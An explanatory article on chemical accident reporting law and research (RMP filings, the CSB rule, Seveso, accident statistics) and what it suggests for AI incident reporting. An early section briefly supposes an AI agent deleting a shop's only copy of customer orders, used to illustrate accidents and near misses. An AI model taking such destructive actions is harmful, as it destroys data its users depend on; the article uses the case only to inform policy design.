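# What chemical accident databases teach about designing AI incident reporting

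## What is an accident database for?

A chemical accident database is a collection of reports on fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites that make, store or use dangerous substances. The European Commission started one in 1984, and the United States has gathered accident histories from thousands of plants since 1999. Regulators and companies read the reports to learn why accidents happen, and researchers use them to study which plants have accidents and whether safety rules work. Legislators are now deciding what companies that develop artificial intelligence must report, how soon and to whom, and the chemical industry has some forty years of experience with those questions.

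### The basic terms

On 26 May 2026 a tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing eleven workers. It released roughly 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a caustic liquid that breaks down wood for papermaking. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate plants, opened an inquiry. According to OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026), an inspection contractor had found ten months before the failure that the tank wall was thinner than the safe minimum. The contractor rated the tank "not fit for continued service" unless the owner corrected the fault, and found the same thinning in October 2025 and February 2026. The company neither repaired the tank nor took it out of use.

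The failure was an *accident*, an unplanned event that caused harm. If operators had spotted a bulge in the wall that morning and drained the tank in time, the mill would have had a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The word *incident* covers both. OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia of workplace safety, gives much the same definitions, taken from the international standard ISO 45001. It adds that some researchers also use "near miss" for hazardous situations in which nothing has happened yet. The Longview inspections found a thin wall, which is a condition rather than an event, so a database that used the narrower definition would have left out all three alarming inspections. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines "chemical accident" more broadly, as any unintentional event with the potential for harm, which includes most near misses.

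A *reporting trigger* is the condition that makes an event reportable. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the owner or operator of a plant must report to the CSB any accidental release that results in a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. Longview met that trigger several times over, but the imagined near miss would not have met it.

*Exposure data* is information on how much risky activity took place, whether or not anything went wrong. It supplies the denominator of an accident rate, and raw counts mislead without it. CSB's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), which set out the reporting rule, breaks down by industry 1,923 releases that killed or hospitalised someone between 2009 and mid-2019. Petroleum refineries had 54 and car repair shops had 11, about a fivefold difference. But the country had only 96 refining firms, against 76,336 car repair firms,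 so refining had nearly 4,000 times as many of these releases per firm. The number of firms is a crude measure of exposure, since one oil company may run several large refineries, but even so it changes the comparison greatly.

The same vocabulary fits software. Suppose a small shop uses an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, to tidy its files. If the agent deletes the only copy of a week's customer orders, that is an accident. If it has to ask permission first and an employee refuses, that is a near miss. A law might set the reporting trigger at a large financial loss, in which case the shop would have nothing to report. The exposure data would be the number of tasks that such agents carried out. Without it, nobody could interpret a list of ten deletions, which would be alarming in a thousand tasks but might not be in a billion.

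### Process safety is not everyday safety

Chemical accident databases deal with *process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes. Everyday workplace safety covers falls, cuts and strained backs, and a good record there is weak evidence about the risk of an explosion.

After a catastrophic process accident at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, examined the company's five American refineries. CBS News reported the panel's central finding that BP had mistaken real improvements in its personal injury rates for a sign that its processes were acceptably safe. A summary by the US Department of Energy (2007) described the result as "a false sense of confidence". The mistake is easy to make because managers watch the figures that change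 from month to month. Minor injuries happen often enough to provide such figures, while a refinery can go for years without a major explosion. A database that pooled the two kinds of event would consist mostly of minor injuries, so its overall trend would mainly reflect them.

### The disasters behind the laws

Four disasters did much to shape the chemical laws of Britain, the European Union and the United States.

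In 1974, a badly designed modification to a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, failed and released several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, at high pressure. The vapour cloud exploded, killing 28 people and damaging 1,821 houses, shops and factories, according to *Major Hazards* (Williams, 1992), a history written from inside the British safety regulator. A committee of experts then proposed to identify dangerous sites, control their hazards, and limit the damage when control failed. Regulations of 1982 made the first step law by requiring companies to notify the regulator of any site that held more than a set amount, the *threshold quantity*, of a listed substance. Britain's general Health and Safety at Work Act also dates from 1974, but it grew out of a committee report of 1972, before the explosion, as the University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act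 is 50* recounts.

Two years after Flixborough, a runaway reaction at a pesticide plant in Seveso, Italy, released dioxin, a highly toxic compound. It contaminated almost 2,000 hectares, and more than 70,000 animals died. The European Community responded in 1982 with the Seveso Directive, its law on major chemical accident hazards. In December 1984, a British minister laid regulations before Parliament to implement the directive (Hansard, 1984). The same year, the Commission began collecting the accident reports that the directive required from member states, in a database now called eMARS (Wood and Fabbri, 2019, *Challenges and opportunities for assessing global progress in reducing chemical accident risks*).

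Neither accident caused as much concern in the United States. In *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) trace the rise in US concern to the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, where a runaway reaction at a Union Carbide plant released toxic gas. They put the toll at about 2,500 dead and 100,000 injured, though other estimates of the deaths are much higher. A later release from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia showed that the danger existed in the United States too. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which required plants to report their chemical inventories to local planners and fire departments, and to notify officials when a hazardous substance escaped.

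In 1989, an explosion at the Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people, injured about 100 and caused more than $1 billion in losses. Congress amended the Clean Air Act the following year and ordered two agencies to write prevention rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers, issued its rule in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Risk Management Program (RMP) rule in 1996, which requires covered plants to file a risk plan and a five-year accident history. The same amendments created the CSB and required it to issue a reporting rule. The board began work in 1998 but didn't publish the rule until 2020, thirty years after the amendments and after a federal judge had ordered it to do so.

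The American laws therefore came in layers, each with its own purpose and its own paperwork.

### Four uses of a report

The most urgent use is to alert responders. Fire crews and doctors need to know within minutes what has escaped and where. EPCRA, as quoted by EPA (2022), requires notice "immediately after the release" by telephone, radio or in person. Under the accompanying regulation, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2022), the company must report what it knows at the time and not delay the notice to find out more. The chemical's name comes first in the list of what the notice should contain. The Longview accident shows why the name matters. The mill radioed for its own medical response team but, OPB reported, did not explain that white liquor had escaped. One member of the team waded into a pool of it to reach a colleague, thinking it was water, and suffered serious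 burns. Naming the chemical over the radio might have prevented that injury, while details such as the cause of the failure or the cost of the damage would not have helped him.

Emergency notifications make poor data because they are written so quickly. Wood and Fabbri leave databases of them out of their survey of accident data because nobody has verified the entries.

A second use is to start an investigation, for which a few hours' delay does little harm. The CSB rule gives companies eight hours to report. The board needs only enough information to decide whether an event falls within its jurisdiction and whether to send a team. It estimates that a company can file the report in about 15 minutes, and several items need an answer only "if known". Explaining the accident takes much longer. Three months after the Longview failure, the board was still working out the cause. The OECD recommends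 that a finished investigation report contain a chronology, the underlying causes, the theories that investigators rejected and why, and recommendations. Nobody can supply that within eight hours, and companies would be likely to guess if the initial form required it.

Researchers who want to measure accident rates and find out which features of a plant predict accidents can wait years for data, but the data must be complete. They need every event that meets the trigger, described in the same terms, and they need the plants that had no accidents. The RMP filings come close to this. Kleindorfer and colleagues used the first wave of filings, from 1999–2000, in which 15,145 plants described themselves and listed any accidents from the previous five years. Some reports reached the EPA five years after the accident, which was too late to help a fire crew but soon enough for statistical analysis.

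The CSB could have served this purpose too, but declined. Some commenters on its draft rule urged it to require more detail and build a comprehensive database. The board replied that Congress had given it reporting powers to support investigations, and that when Congress wants an agency to analyse trends, as with motor vehicle defects, it says so clearly in the statute. The board also acknowledged that its existing list of 1,923 releases was not designed to produce valid statistics, that much of the information came from first-day news coverage, and that staff could check only a limited number of events each year. The refinery and car repair figures above have the same weakness, but the gap between them is too large for any plausible error to account for it.

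The remaining use is to inform the public, and much of the value comes before any accident. People who live near a plant want to know what it stores and how far a release could travel. Informing them was one of the RMP rule's three aims, in the hope that they would press companies to reduce the danger. After a release, EPCRA requires state and local bodies to make the company's detailed written follow-up available to the public, as EPA's *EPCRA Emergency Release Notifications* explains. But published information can also help people who want to cause harm. Kleindorfer and colleagues note that security concerns led the EPA to cut back its distribution of worst-case accident scenarios. A public website may therefore have to omit some details of a hazard that a fire chief needs.

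The CSB has partly tested whether one report could do all four jobs. Many companies asked it to rely on calls to the National Response Center, the federal hotline for releases of oil and chemicals, instead of creating another reporting duty. When the CSB compared the hotline's records with the 1,923 releases it knew of from other sources, it found a match for only 253, or 13 percent. One reason is that some laws require a call only when a release exceeds a threshold quantity, even though smaller releases can kill people.

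Separate reports have drawbacks, though. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, complained in the same proceedings that each agency had its own deadlines, definition of a reportable accident and list of chemicals, although much of the information overlapped. The board adopted a modest, sensible compromise. A company that has made the required call to the hotline can satisfy the CSB by sending it the hotline's report number within 30 minutes. That number links the separate reports, and the company does not have to give the same information twice.

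### Why the chemical record bears on AI

In 2025 and 2026, legislators began requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report incidents. These legislators face the choices that chemical regulators faced after Bhopal and Pasadena. They must decide which events to require reports of, and if they choose only actual harm, they will not learn about near misses, such as a deletion that an employee stopped in time. They must set a deadline, which depends on whether the reports are for people who can contain the damage or people who will study it later. They must decide whether to collect exposure data, such as how much the systems are used, because without it a rise in reports could mean more dangerous systems or more use. They must also decide how much to publish when a full account of a failure might teach others to reproduce it.

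Chemical regulation is a good place to look for answers because reporting is compulsory, so the records do not depend only on what journalists notice or companies volunteer. The RMP filings also form a register of plants with and without accidents, which is rare in any field. Kleindorfer and colleagues could therefore follow 10,446 plants that filed in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Critics have also had decades to find faults in the reporting. In 1992, Williams mentioned a suspicion of large-scale underreporting during the Seveso Directive's first decade, and he expected a sharper definition of "major accident" to help correct it.

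The comparison has limits. Wood and Fabbri warn that years without a serious accident may be due to luck, not reduced risk, and that past accidents are an especially poor guide to relatively new industries. AI is one of those industries. Chemical plants are also easier to register. A plant stays at one address and holds a substance that an inspector can weigh, whereas copies of a single AI model may be in use at thousands of businesses at once. A regulator who wants a register like the EPA's must therefore first decide what to count instead of plants.

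## How were chemical companies made to report accidents?

For its register, the EPA required a filing from every plant that held more than a set amount of a dangerous substance, even if the plant had never had an accident. Other regulators required a report only after an accident, or left the records with the companies. These choices largely determined what anyone could later learn from the reports.

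### Which plants must file

The RMP rule covers a plant if any of its processes, such as a refrigeration system or a chlorine tank with its pipework, holds more than the threshold quantity of a listed substance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* list 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances. In principle, an owner can check whether the rule applies by comparing the amount in the equipment with a figure in a table, without judging how dangerous the plant is overall.

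But the rule misses any hazard that is not on the list. Fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate exploded at the West Fertilizer site in Texas in 2013 and killed 15 people. It is still not listed, and the CSB (2026) has again urged the EPA to add it. Since 2002, the board has also asked for coverage of reactive hazards, which include combinations of chemicals that become dangerous under particular process conditions. After some businesses that sold or used propane and other fuels objected to the rule, Congress passed a law in August 1999 that exempted many of them.

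Companies can also leave the register by keeping less of a hazardous chemical. Only 12,065 plants filed in 2004–2005, about a fifth fewer than in the first wave. Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute much of the fall to owners who cut their stocks or diluted their solutions to get below a threshold. Many plants also switched to safer materials. Some waterworks, for example, replaced chlorine gas with other disinfectants. These changes reduce the danger, which was one purpose of the rule. But the count may also have fallen because some plants that were required to file didn't.

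The rule sorts processes into three program levels. Program 1, the least strict, is for processes that have had no accident with specified off-site harm in the past five years and have no schools, hospitals or other public places within reach of a worst-case release. Program 3, the strictest, is for processes that don't qualify for Program 1 and either fall under the federal workplace standard for process safety or belong to one of ten listed industries. Program 2 covers the rest, many of them simpler processes at smaller businesses. In the first wave of filings, 47 percent of plants had at least one Program 3 process.

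A higher program level requires more prevention work, but the duty to report accidents is the same at all three levels. This is because, according to EPA's *Program 1 Five-year Accident History and Hazard Assessment Differences*, a release that harms only people on site points to safety problems that could later cause one that reaches the neighbours.

### What a plant must file

A filing begins with registration. The company gives the plant's location, parent company and number of full-time employees, and the largest quantity of each listed substance in each process. It also states which government agency last inspected the plant for safety, and when. Researchers later used these entries to compare plants by size, hazard and ownership.

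The prevention section is mostly dates. For a Program 3 process, the company states when it last analysed the process for hazards, reviewed its training, inspected its equipment, audited its compliance and investigated an incident. It also lists the major hazards it found and the controls it uses. An outsider can tell from this that a review took place, but not whether it was done well.

The company must also estimate how far away a worst-case release could cause serious injury, and how many people live within that distance. The worst-case scenario assumes that the largest amount held in any single vessel escapes suddenly. A second, "alternative" scenario describes a more likely release.

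Section 68.42 of the rule, reprinted by FindLaw, defines which accidents a company must include in its five-year accident history. The history must cover any accidental release from a covered process that caused "deaths, injuries, or significant property damage on site". It must also cover releases that caused known deaths, injuries, property damage, evacuations, orders to shelter indoors or environmental damage off site.

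The EPA explained these terms in its January 1999 guidance, *Five-Year Accident History*. An injury counts if it requires medical treatment beyond first aid. Off site, any known property damage counts, however small, and so does the loss of leaves from a neighbour's shrubs. The company does not have to search for off-site damage, but it must report what it could reasonably be expected to know, for example from newspapers. The guidance does not say what sum makes on-site damage "significant", and companies later interpreted the word differently.

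Suppose a valve on a waterworks' chlorine tank leaks briefly, and the fire service orders people in nearby houses to stay indoors. The gas injures nobody, but the waterworks must report the release because people had to shelter. If the wind had carried the same gas across an empty car park, the waterworks would probably not have had to report it. The reporting requirement depends on a release's consequences, so the wind's direction can affect whether an event enters the database.

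For each accident, the company must supply:

- the date, time and duration of the release, the chemicals, and an estimate of the quantity;
- the form of the release (gas, evaporating liquid, fire or explosion) and its source, such as a pipe, valve or pump;
- the weather, if known;
- deaths and injuries on site, with separate figures for employees, emergency responders and others, and the cost of damage;
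- known off-site effects, including the number of people who evacuated or sheltered;
- the initiating event and the contributing factors, if known;
- whether anyone notified outside responders, if known; and
- the changes that the company made afterwards.

The guidance separates the initiating event from the contributing factors. For the initiating event, a company chooses between equipment failure, human error, weather and "unknown". It can also tick any of eleven contributing factors, which range from poor process design to management error. For example, if a corroded vessel wall cracks, the initiating event is equipment failure. If the company had also neglected its inspections, it can record a maintenance failure as a contributing factor, which is more useful than the initiating event to another plant trying to avoid the same accident. Under the guidance, companies should also correct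 any figures they hastily gave responders, because the first estimates are often wrong.

Plants without accidents must still file everything else, and their filings supply the exposure data. These plants make up nearly all of the register. In 2002, plants reported 201 accidents, so even if each happened at a different plant, more than 98 percent of the roughly 12,000 plants had none that year.

### Checks, costs and deadlines

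Nearly all companies filed electronically, filling in a standard template called RMP*Submit and mailing the diskette to the EPA, which loaded the data into its database, RMP*Info. The software imposed a common format and checked, among other things, that figures fell within a set range. Such checks stop impossible entries but cannot detect a plausible figure that is wrong.

Kleindorfer and colleagues collected figures from a sample of companies before the first deadline, in June 1999. The work took from 200 hours at some small companies to nearly 3,000 at some large plants, including consultants' time. For one person, that is between five weeks and almost a year and a half of full-time work.

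The accident history was probably a small part of the reporting work. Companies already had much of the information because other laws required it, and the managers the researchers interviewed had the most trouble with the worst-case and alternative scenarios.

At first, companies could wait until their next five-yearly filing to report accidents. In April 2004 the EPA amended the rule to require companies to add each reportable accident to their filing within six months, which still gives them time to investigate before reporting the causes. The EPA also added uncontrolled chemical reactions to the list of possible causes.

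Companies must also meet deadlines for updating the rest of the register. A company must revise its filing within six months of certain changes to its processes, and before a new listed substance exceeds the threshold quantity. If the rule no longer applies to a plant, the company has six months to tell the EPA. These updates let the EPA compare accident reports with a current list of plants.

### Three other designs

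The table compares the RMP rule with three other laws on chemical accidents.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMP rule, as amended in 2004 | Release from a covered process that causes death, injury, significant on-site damage or known off-site harm | Six months | EPA | Accident statistics and public information |
| Process Safety Management standard, 1992 | None: no duty to report process accidents to the agency | None | None; records stay with the company | Prevention inside the plant |
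| Seveso II Directive, 1996 | Major accident, such as one death or six people on site in hospital for at least 24 hours | "As soon as practicable" | National authority, which informs the European Commission | Preventing major accidents across the EU |
| CSB rule, 2020 | Release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage | Eight hours | CSB | Deciding whether to investigate |

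The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued the Process Safety Management standard, a workplace rule, in 1992. The standard requires much the same prevention work as Program 3, including training, equipment maintenance and control over changes to a process. The agency can enforce those practices without collecting accident reports, but it cannot calculate an accident rate for the industry from papers kept in thousands of separate offices.

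Under Seveso II, the second version of the European directive (the EU has since adopted a third), companies reported to national authorities, which passed reports of major accidents on to the Commission. The criteria were strict and mostly numerical. Besides the deaths and hospital stays in the table, they included damage of at least 2 million ECU (the euro's forerunner) on site or half a million off site. An evacuation counted if it lasted more than two hours and the number of people multiplied by the hours came to at least 500. Evacuating 200 people for three hours would therefore have qualified, but evacuating 100 for the same time would not. Under the RMP rule, any known off-site evacuation is enough.

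Although the reporting criteria were precise, Kleindorfer and colleagues found that member states had delayed their submissions by three years or more, and that some of the data were poor. Each report had to pass through a national government before it reached the Commission, so it could still arrive late even if the company had filed it on time.

The CSB's rule has no threshold quantity, but it requires a fairly serious outcome. It counts an injury as serious if it leads to death or hospital admission, and damage as substantial if it is at least $1 million. If a worker needs stitches after a release, a plant covered by the RMP rule must therefore report the release to the EPA if the substance is also covered, but not to the CSB.

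The CSB has also tried to make reporting the safer choice. Its guidance on the rule, *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2022), tells companies to report when they are unsure. A company faces no penalty for an unnecessary report, but failure to make a required one could lead to enforcement by the EPA. Companies also have 30 days to correct mistakes or add new facts without penalty, which the guidance calls a "safe harbor". The term usually means a broader legal promise that, within stated limits, regulators will not use a prompt and candid report to punish the reporter. The CSB's version protects a company from penalties for mistakes in its first report, but not from the consequences of the accident.

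### How much does the trigger change the count?

The EU recorded 27, 20 and 29 major accidents under Seveso II in 2000, 2001 and 2002, while American plants reported 174, 188 and 201 under the RMP rule. Kleindorfer and colleagues describe the American figure as about ten times the European one, but over the three years it is closer to seven times. They attribute the gap mainly to lower American reporting triggers and the larger number of regulated American plants. They knew of no evidence that differences in technology or management explained it.

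How much of the gap the triggers explain depends on how many sites each law covered, and their report gives inconsistent counts. It puts the number of Seveso sites at about 3,000 in one place and about 10,000 in another. (It also gives both 14,000 and 12,000 for RMP plants, which matters less.) With 3,000 Seveso sites and 14,000 RMP plants, the annual rates are about 8 and 13 accidents per 1,000 sites. Most of the gap then comes from the number of sites, and the difference left for the triggers to explain is less than twofold. With 10,000 Seveso sites, the European rate drops to about 2.5 per 1,000, and the American rate is more than five times as high. The triggers could then be the main cause of the gap.

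Deaths provide a partial check, since a single death could trigger a report under either law. The Seveso reports for 1994 to 2004 listed 153 deaths, while the two waves of RMP filings, covering roughly the same years, listed 80. The European total is higher even without the 52 deaths from two disasters, at Enschede in the Netherlands and Toulouse in France. The comparison is rough because the two laws cover different substances. Still, Europe reported fewer accidents but more deaths, as one would expect if its criteria filtered out milder events. The larger American accident count is therefore no evidence that American plants were more dangerous.

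### Who can read the filings?

The EPA planned to put the filings, including the worst-case scenarios, on the internet. The FBI and others objected that a searchable national collection of such scenarios could help terrorists choose targets. In August 1999 Congress restricted access to the scenarios, in the same law that exempted the fuel businesses. The EPA then put a version of the database online without them, but withdrew it shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004, for security reasons, it stopped requiring companies to describe the scenarios in the summaries of their plans.

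Kleindorfer and colleagues reported in 2007 that anyone could still request the database, without the scenarios, under the Freedom of Information Act. Visitors to 50 federal reading rooms could also see the full filings of a limited number of plants. These arrangements suited patient researchers better than families who wanted to know which chemicals a nearby factory stored.

Congress was reasonable in 1999 to treat worst-case scenarios differently from accident records. A worst-case scenario gives an attacker an estimate of how many people a release could reach. A record of past accidents is much less useful to an attacker, but it helps neighbours judge how well a company runs its plant. The 2001 withdrawal removed both from the internet.

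Public access has since changed with successive administrations. Amendments in 2017 expanded disclosure, a revision in 2019 reduced it, and amendments in 2024 expanded it again. In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed another reduction. The proposal would keep the RMP Public Data Tool, an online search service, but remove the map and limit searches to the county level. The RMP website's menu that month, as shown on EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), did not list the tool. Under access to RMP information, it listed the reading rooms and the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, which tells people whether a release could affect a given address.

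Kleindorfer and colleagues noted in 2003 that a search by county can miss a plant. Some large plants lie across a county boundary, and a company may register such a plant in the county that contains the plant's entrance or office. If the chemicals are on the other side of the boundary, people who live beside them could search their own county and not find the plant, although a map would show it.

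### The dispute over the 2024 amendments

The EPA has repeatedly rewritten the prevention parts of the RMP rule. It added requirements in 2017, but most never took effect. In 2019 it rescinded or modified many of them, and in 2024 it restored a large part of the 2017 rule. The February 2026 proposal would undo much of the 2024 version.

The most expensive part of the 2024 amendments concerns safer technology. Refineries and chemical manufacturers must consider whether they could use less dangerous substances or processes, and some must adopt at least one practicable safeguard. The amendments also require companies to give employees a way to report hazards, accidents and violations, and to publish their reasons for rejecting certain safety recommendations. After a single reportable accident, a plant in Program 2 or 3 must have an outside party audit its compliance.

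The audit requirement may discourage reporting. Since a reported accident leads to an audit, a manager who is unsure whether on-site damage was "significant" has a reason to decide that it wasn't.

The EPA wants its proposal to bring the rule back into line with the Process Safety Management standard and remove duplicate duties. It estimates net savings of about $235–240 million a year, mostly from dropping the duty to adopt safer technology. It also argues that no specific data show that the new requirements would prevent accidents, and that many plants already prevent them. As evidence, it cites a fall in reported accidents from 147 at 12,396 plants in 2014 to 81 at 11,510 plants in 2023.

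The shrinking register explains little of that fall, since the rate also dropped, from about 12 to 7 accidents per 1,000 plants. But fewer reports may not mean fewer accidents. In July 2026, the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ) highlighted an article reporting the opposite trend. According to SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), industrial releases that injured or killed people had risen by nearly 50 percent "in recent years".

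The EPA's demand for specific data is also difficult to meet. In 2019 it compared accident rates nationwide with those in states and localities that already had similar programmes, some with safer-technology requirements. Rates in those places were no lower, and the EPA concluded that a national requirement would probably not work. In 2022 it looked again at New Jersey, which has such a programme, and found between zero and two accidents a year in the relevant industries, too few to show whether the programme worked.

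In its comments of May 2026, the CSB called the proposal "a significant step backwards". It said the two sets of rules do not duplicate each other, because the workplace standard protects only employees while the RMP rule also protects people who live nearby. It also pointed out that most companies have not yet had to meet the 2024 requirements. If the EPA removes them now because nobody has proved that they work, there will be no way to find out whether they do. The EPA can reply that companies should not have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an experiment, but that is an objection to the cost rather than to the lack of data.

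The board used Honeywell's plant in Geismar, Louisiana, as its example on audits. A release of hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas, killed an employee there in October 2021. In January 2023 an explosion released more than 800 pounds of hydrogen fluoride and 1,600 pounds of chlorine, and in June 2024 another hydrogen fluoride release seriously injured a contract worker. Honeywell had audited the plant itself in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Under the 2024 amendments, Honeywell would have had to use an outside auditor in 2023 because of the 2021 death, and that audit might have found the plant's weaknesses before the third accident.

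The EPA has offered two alternatives. One would abolish outside audits. The other would require them only after two reportable accidents in five years, and would expire after ten years whatever the results. According to the CSB, even the second version would not have required an outside audit at Geismar until 2026. The case shows how much protection can depend on whether audits are required after one accident or two, though one plant cannot show that outside audits work in general.

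The EPA had not issued a final rule by August 2026, when the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. The 2024 amendments remain law until the EPA issues one, but companies have until 10 May 2027 to comply with most of the new requirements. If the agency finishes before then, it will remove many of those requirements before any company has had to meet them, as happened with the 2017 rule.

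## Which plants had accidents?

Regulators and companies would like to know which plants are likely to have accidents. The first RMP filings let researchers study this because they contained the same kinds of information about the 1,173 plants that reported accidents and the nearly 14,000 that reported none. With EPA support, a team of economists, statisticians and epidemiologists at the University of Pennsylvania used the filings to look for differences between the two groups.

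A small share of plants had most of the accidents. Kleindorfer and colleagues counted 835 plants that reported one accident in the previous five years and 338 that reported more than one. Those 338 plants, about 2 percent of the register, had 1,061 of the 1,896 accidents. Chance alone cannot explain this, because if every plant had accidents at the same average rate, about 110 plants would have had more than one, and probably none would have had five. Instead, 56 plants had five or more, and one had 15.

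The type of business accounts for some of the difference. Petroleum refineries reported 176 accidents, the most of any industry. Farm suppliers made up more than a quarter of the register but reported only 90 accidents. That is about 2 for every 100 plants, compared with about 8 for every 100 sewage works. But plants in the same industry differ greatly in size and in what they store, so the researchers needed a finer measure.

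### Size and hazard

Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe (2003), in *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release of Chemicals*, asked how accidents between 1995 and 1999 varied with a plant's size, its chemicals and the other regulations it had to follow. They measured size by the number of full-time employees. Hazard was harder to measure, because plants hold different chemicals in different amounts, so they devised a *total hazard measure*:

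total hazard = the sum, over all listed chemicals on site, of log₂(maximum quantity ÷ threshold quantity)

A logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. Suppose a plant holds up to 10,000 pounds of a chemical whose threshold quantity is 2,500 pounds. That is 4 times the threshold, or two doublings, so the chemical adds 2 to the plant's total hazard measure. The plant also holds up to 80,000 pounds of a chemical with a threshold of 10,000 pounds, which is 8 times the threshold and adds 3, for a total of 5. A plant with a single chemical at 32 times its threshold would also score 5, and a plant with a single chemical exactly at its threshold would score 0. Because the EPA set lower thresholds for more dangerous substances, dividing by the threshold puts a small stock of a very toxic gas and a large stock of a milder one on roughly the same scale.

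The hazard measure leaves out temperature, pressure and the condition of the equipment. The worst-case scenarios in the filings might have added useful detail, but Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) explain in *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data* that security restrictions kept them from using those scenarios in their statistical work. They do note that plants with a higher hazard measure tended to have more severe worst-case scenarios.

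Larger and more hazardous plants were much more likely to have an accident. Fewer than 3 percent of plants with under 10 employees had one in the five years, compared with nearly 30 percent of plants with about 1,000. Above that size the risk levelled off. Fewer than 4 percent of plants with a hazard measure below 5 had an accident, compared with about 40 percent of those that scored between 50 and 150. The figure approached 100 percent for the few plants that scored 300 to 400, though the estimates are least certain in that range. The risk of an accident that injured a worker rose similarly, from 3 or 4 percent at the least hazardous plants to about 30 percent at those that scored between 50 and 150.

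Larger plants had a higher accident risk, contrary to a common belief that small operators cause most accidents, but this result depends on counting by plant. A plant with 1,000 employees had roughly ten times the accident risk of a plant with nine, but more than a hundred times as many workers, so its risk per employee was lower. The better measure depends on its use. Someone who lives beside a plant cares about the risk from that plant, while an insurer that covers workers may care more about the risk per employee.

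Toxic substances were more strongly associated with injuries to workers, and flammable ones with damage to property. Plants in the Mid-Atlantic, Southeast and South Central states had the most accidents, mostly because they were larger and held more chemicals. However, accidents costing more than $100,000 were still unusually common in the South Central region after the researchers adjusted for size and hazard.

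One weakness is that companies reported the quantities they held when they filed, but the accidents had happened during the five years before. If a company cut its stocks after an accident, the data would show an accident at a low-hazard plant. Such cases would make hazard look less important than it was.

### Why did the strictly regulated plants have more accidents?

Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe also compared plants under three other regulatory programs. Plants subject to EPCRA, the right-to-know law passed after Bhopal, had a modestly higher accident risk than other RMP plants. The risk was much higher at plants covered by the Process Safety Management standard and at plants that needed a Title V permit, which the Clean Air Act requires of large sources of air pollution.

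Those figures alone can't show whether regulation works, because legislators and regulators aim strict rules at dangerous plants, which have more accidents whether or not the rules work. A plant's hazard affects both how it is regulated and how likely it is to have an accident. This creates an association between regulation and accidents that can make regulation seem useless or even harmful. Statisticians call this *confounding*, and the hazard is the confounder.

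An invented example shows how misleading the effect can be. Suppose a strict rule cuts accident risk by a quarter at every plant it covers, and it covers most high-hazard plants but few others.

| | High-hazard plants with accidents | Low-hazard plants with accidents | All plants with accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the strict rule | 120 of 800 (15%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 123 of 1,000 (12.3%) |
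| Not under the rule | 40 of 200 (20%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

The regulated plants do better in each of the first two columns, but they look more than twice as dangerous in the last column because most of them are high-hazard plants. A fair comparison requires either looking at each group separately or using a statistical model that adjusts for hazard.

When the researchers adjusted for size and total hazard, nearly all the excess risk disappeared for the EPCRA and Title V plants, but only about half disappeared for plants under the Process Safety Management standard. The rest most likely remains because the hazard measure doesn't capture how plants use their chemicals. A plant that heats a chemical under pressure is more likely to come under the standard than one that merely stores the same amount. Plants with the more demanding safety systems may also have been better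 at noticing and reporting accidents.

The adjusted figures do not show how many accidents the standard prevented, because nobody knows how many these plants would have had without it. The rule's benefit is visible in the invented example only because the two hazard groups are perfectly defined. With a cruder measure of hazard, some of the confounding would remain and could hide the benefit.

Comparisons between AI developers could mislead in the same way. A law might cover only the developers of the most capable models, and those developers may have more incidents than others because their models can do more and have more users. Without data on capability and use, a regulator could not tell whether the law was working.

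### Debt, sales and profits

A company's finances might affect how much it spends on safety. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* (Kleindorfer, Elliott and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the evidence from the filings. It compared each parent company's accidents and injuries with its finances in the previous year, adjusting for the average size and hazard of its plants. Using the previous year's finances makes it less likely that the accidents caused the financial trouble. Complete public accounts for 1994–2000 were available for only 306 parent companies, which owned 2,023 plants, or about 13 percent of the register.

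The main measure of debt was the debt-to-equity ratio, a company's long-term debt divided by the shareholders' stake in it. Each doubling of the ratio was associated with a 12.2 percent higher risk of injury from chemical accidents at the company's plants (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 21.7 percent). If that relationship holds throughout the range, a company with a ratio of 4 would have about 26 percent more injury risk than a similar company with a ratio of 1. For accidents of all kinds, the estimate was 6.3 percent per doubling, but the interval ran from slightly below zero to 12.8 percent, so the data are consistent with no effect.

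Each additional billion dollars in a company's sales was associated with a 1.9 percent lower risk of an accident (interval 0.4 to 3.4 percent) and a 2.6 percent lower risk of injury (0.7 to 4.5 percent). The results for profit were mixed. Accidents were slightly less common at companies with a higher return on equity, but showed no detectable link with return on assets. The researchers tested eight pairings of a financial measure with accidents or injuries, and four were statistically significant. That is more than chance would usually produce, though the weaker results deserve some caution.

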